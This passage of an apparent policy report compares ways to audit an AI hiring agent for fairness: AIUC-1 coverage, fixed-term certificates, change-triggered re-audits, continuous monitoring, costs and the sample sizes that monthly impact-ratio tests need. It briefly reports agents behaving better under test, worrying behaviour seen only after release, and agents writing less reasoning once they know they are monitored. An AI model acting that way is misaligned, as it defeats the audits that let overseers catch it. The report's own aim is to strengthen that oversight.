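AIUC-1 partly covers training data, decision logic and bias controls, but it leaves questions about fairness open in all three. A rule against training on customers' information without permission protects those customers, but it doesn't show whether old hiring decisions taught the model to prefer younger applicants. The standard covers how decisions are recorded better than what caused them. A safeguard against discriminatory output might stop the hiring agent from insulting an older applicant but not from ranking that applicant lower because of age. Some of the safety and society controls also depend on judgment, and a vendor can satisfy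 them with documents alone.

AIUC-1 examines an agent more directly than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. AIUC-1's quarterly tests could catch a new security fault months before the next annual audit. Because the certificate reflects the annual audit, an employer should ask for the latest quarterly results and check that they cover the agent's current model, tools and data flows.

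### Certificates, re-audits and continuous monitoring

Fixed-term certificates, re-audit rules and continuous monitoring would catch different problems in the hiring agent. A fixed-term certificate lasts for a set period, such as a year. A re-audit rule requires a new audit after defined changes, such as a new model version, a rewritten instruction for ranking candidates, or the agent's first use for another kind of job. In continuous monitoring, someone checks results from real use every day, week or month.

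| | Fixed-term certificate | Re-audit after defined changes | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A predictable fee each year | Rises with the number of changes | Setting up the records, then staff time every month |
| Independence | An outsider signs, though the vendor usually pays | An outsider signs, but the vendor may decide which changes count | Weak if the vendor runs it, stronger if an outsider receives the records directly |
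| The developer replaces the model | Caught at the next audit | Caught when the change triggers an audit | Caught once results shift enough |
| Recruiters' preferences build up in memory | Caught at the next audit, if the auditor tests with real memories | Missed, because nobody made a defined change | Caught once results shift enough |
| Applicants start using their own agents | Caught at the next audit, if the sample is recent | Missed, unless the rule covers new kinds of user | Caught if the records identify these applications |
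| The agent behaves better under test | Caught only if the auditor also uses real decisions | Caught only if the auditor also uses real decisions | Caught if it affects measured results |

Re-audits can become expensive. If a full audit costs $30,000 and the vendor makes eight changes a year that qualify for a re-audit, auditing each one would cost $240,000. The auditor could instead keep a private set of past applications and run them on the old and new versions for $2,000 per change. If only two changes shifted the results enough to need a full audit, the total would be $76,000. The auditor should also run the old version twice to learn how much its decisions vary by chance.

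Re-audits also depend on someone reporting the change. The vendor knows when it rewrites an instruction, but the model's developer may update the model without telling the vendor everything that changed. The contract should require both to report changes, and the traces should record the model version so that the auditor can check whether it has changed.

Some failures appear only in use, which is the case for continuous monitoring. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but saw the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring that use. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but wants control to depend more on gradual release, live data and repeated decisions about whether to keep a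 system running.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose statistical monitoring. The auditor turns a requirement into a measurable constraint, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.80. The auditor then estimates the risk that the system is violating the constraint, and steps in when the risk passes an agreed limit. They would count an audit as a success if developers used its findings to update the system and the new version then passed. Their paper includes no trial on a deployed agent.

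Repeated checks need a stricter standard of proof than a single audit. If an auditor tests a fair agent every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46.

Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 12 keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm at about 5%, but the auditor then needs more data. Suppose the agent starts shortlisting 30% of men and 22.5% of women, a ratio of 0.75. A single test would need about 540 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At the stricter monthly threshold, each test would need about 940. A vendor that handles 50,000 decisions a month could collect that many in days, while an employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month would need more than nine months.

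Some methods that Vadlamani and colleagues recommend also rely on assumptions that may fail once the agent is in use. "Conformal fairness", for example, builds on a technique that predicts a set of likely answers instead of a single one and controls how often the set leaves out the right answer. The auditor checks it on new cases that must be exchangeable with the original ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would lose no information. If applicants in October differ systematically from those in March, the two groups are not exchangeable. The auditor may also learn the right answers late, or never learn them for rejected applicants.

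Monitoring that relies on an agent's written reasoning may also become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning after learning that they are being monitored. Selection rates are less affected, because an auditor can calculate them from records of who applied and who was shortlisted, without relying on what the agent wrote.

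*Frontier AI Auditing* reserves continuous auditing for its highest level of assurance, but monitoring a hiring agent's monthly impact ratios requires much less access. The vendor or employer can calculate the ratios, and an outside auditor can check a random sample against the original records. A low ratio or a defined change would then trigger a full audit, and a yearly audit would still look for problems that nobody had thought to monitor. An employer with few applicants should spend more of its budget on re-audits with test cases, because its monthly figures would take too long to reveal a gap.
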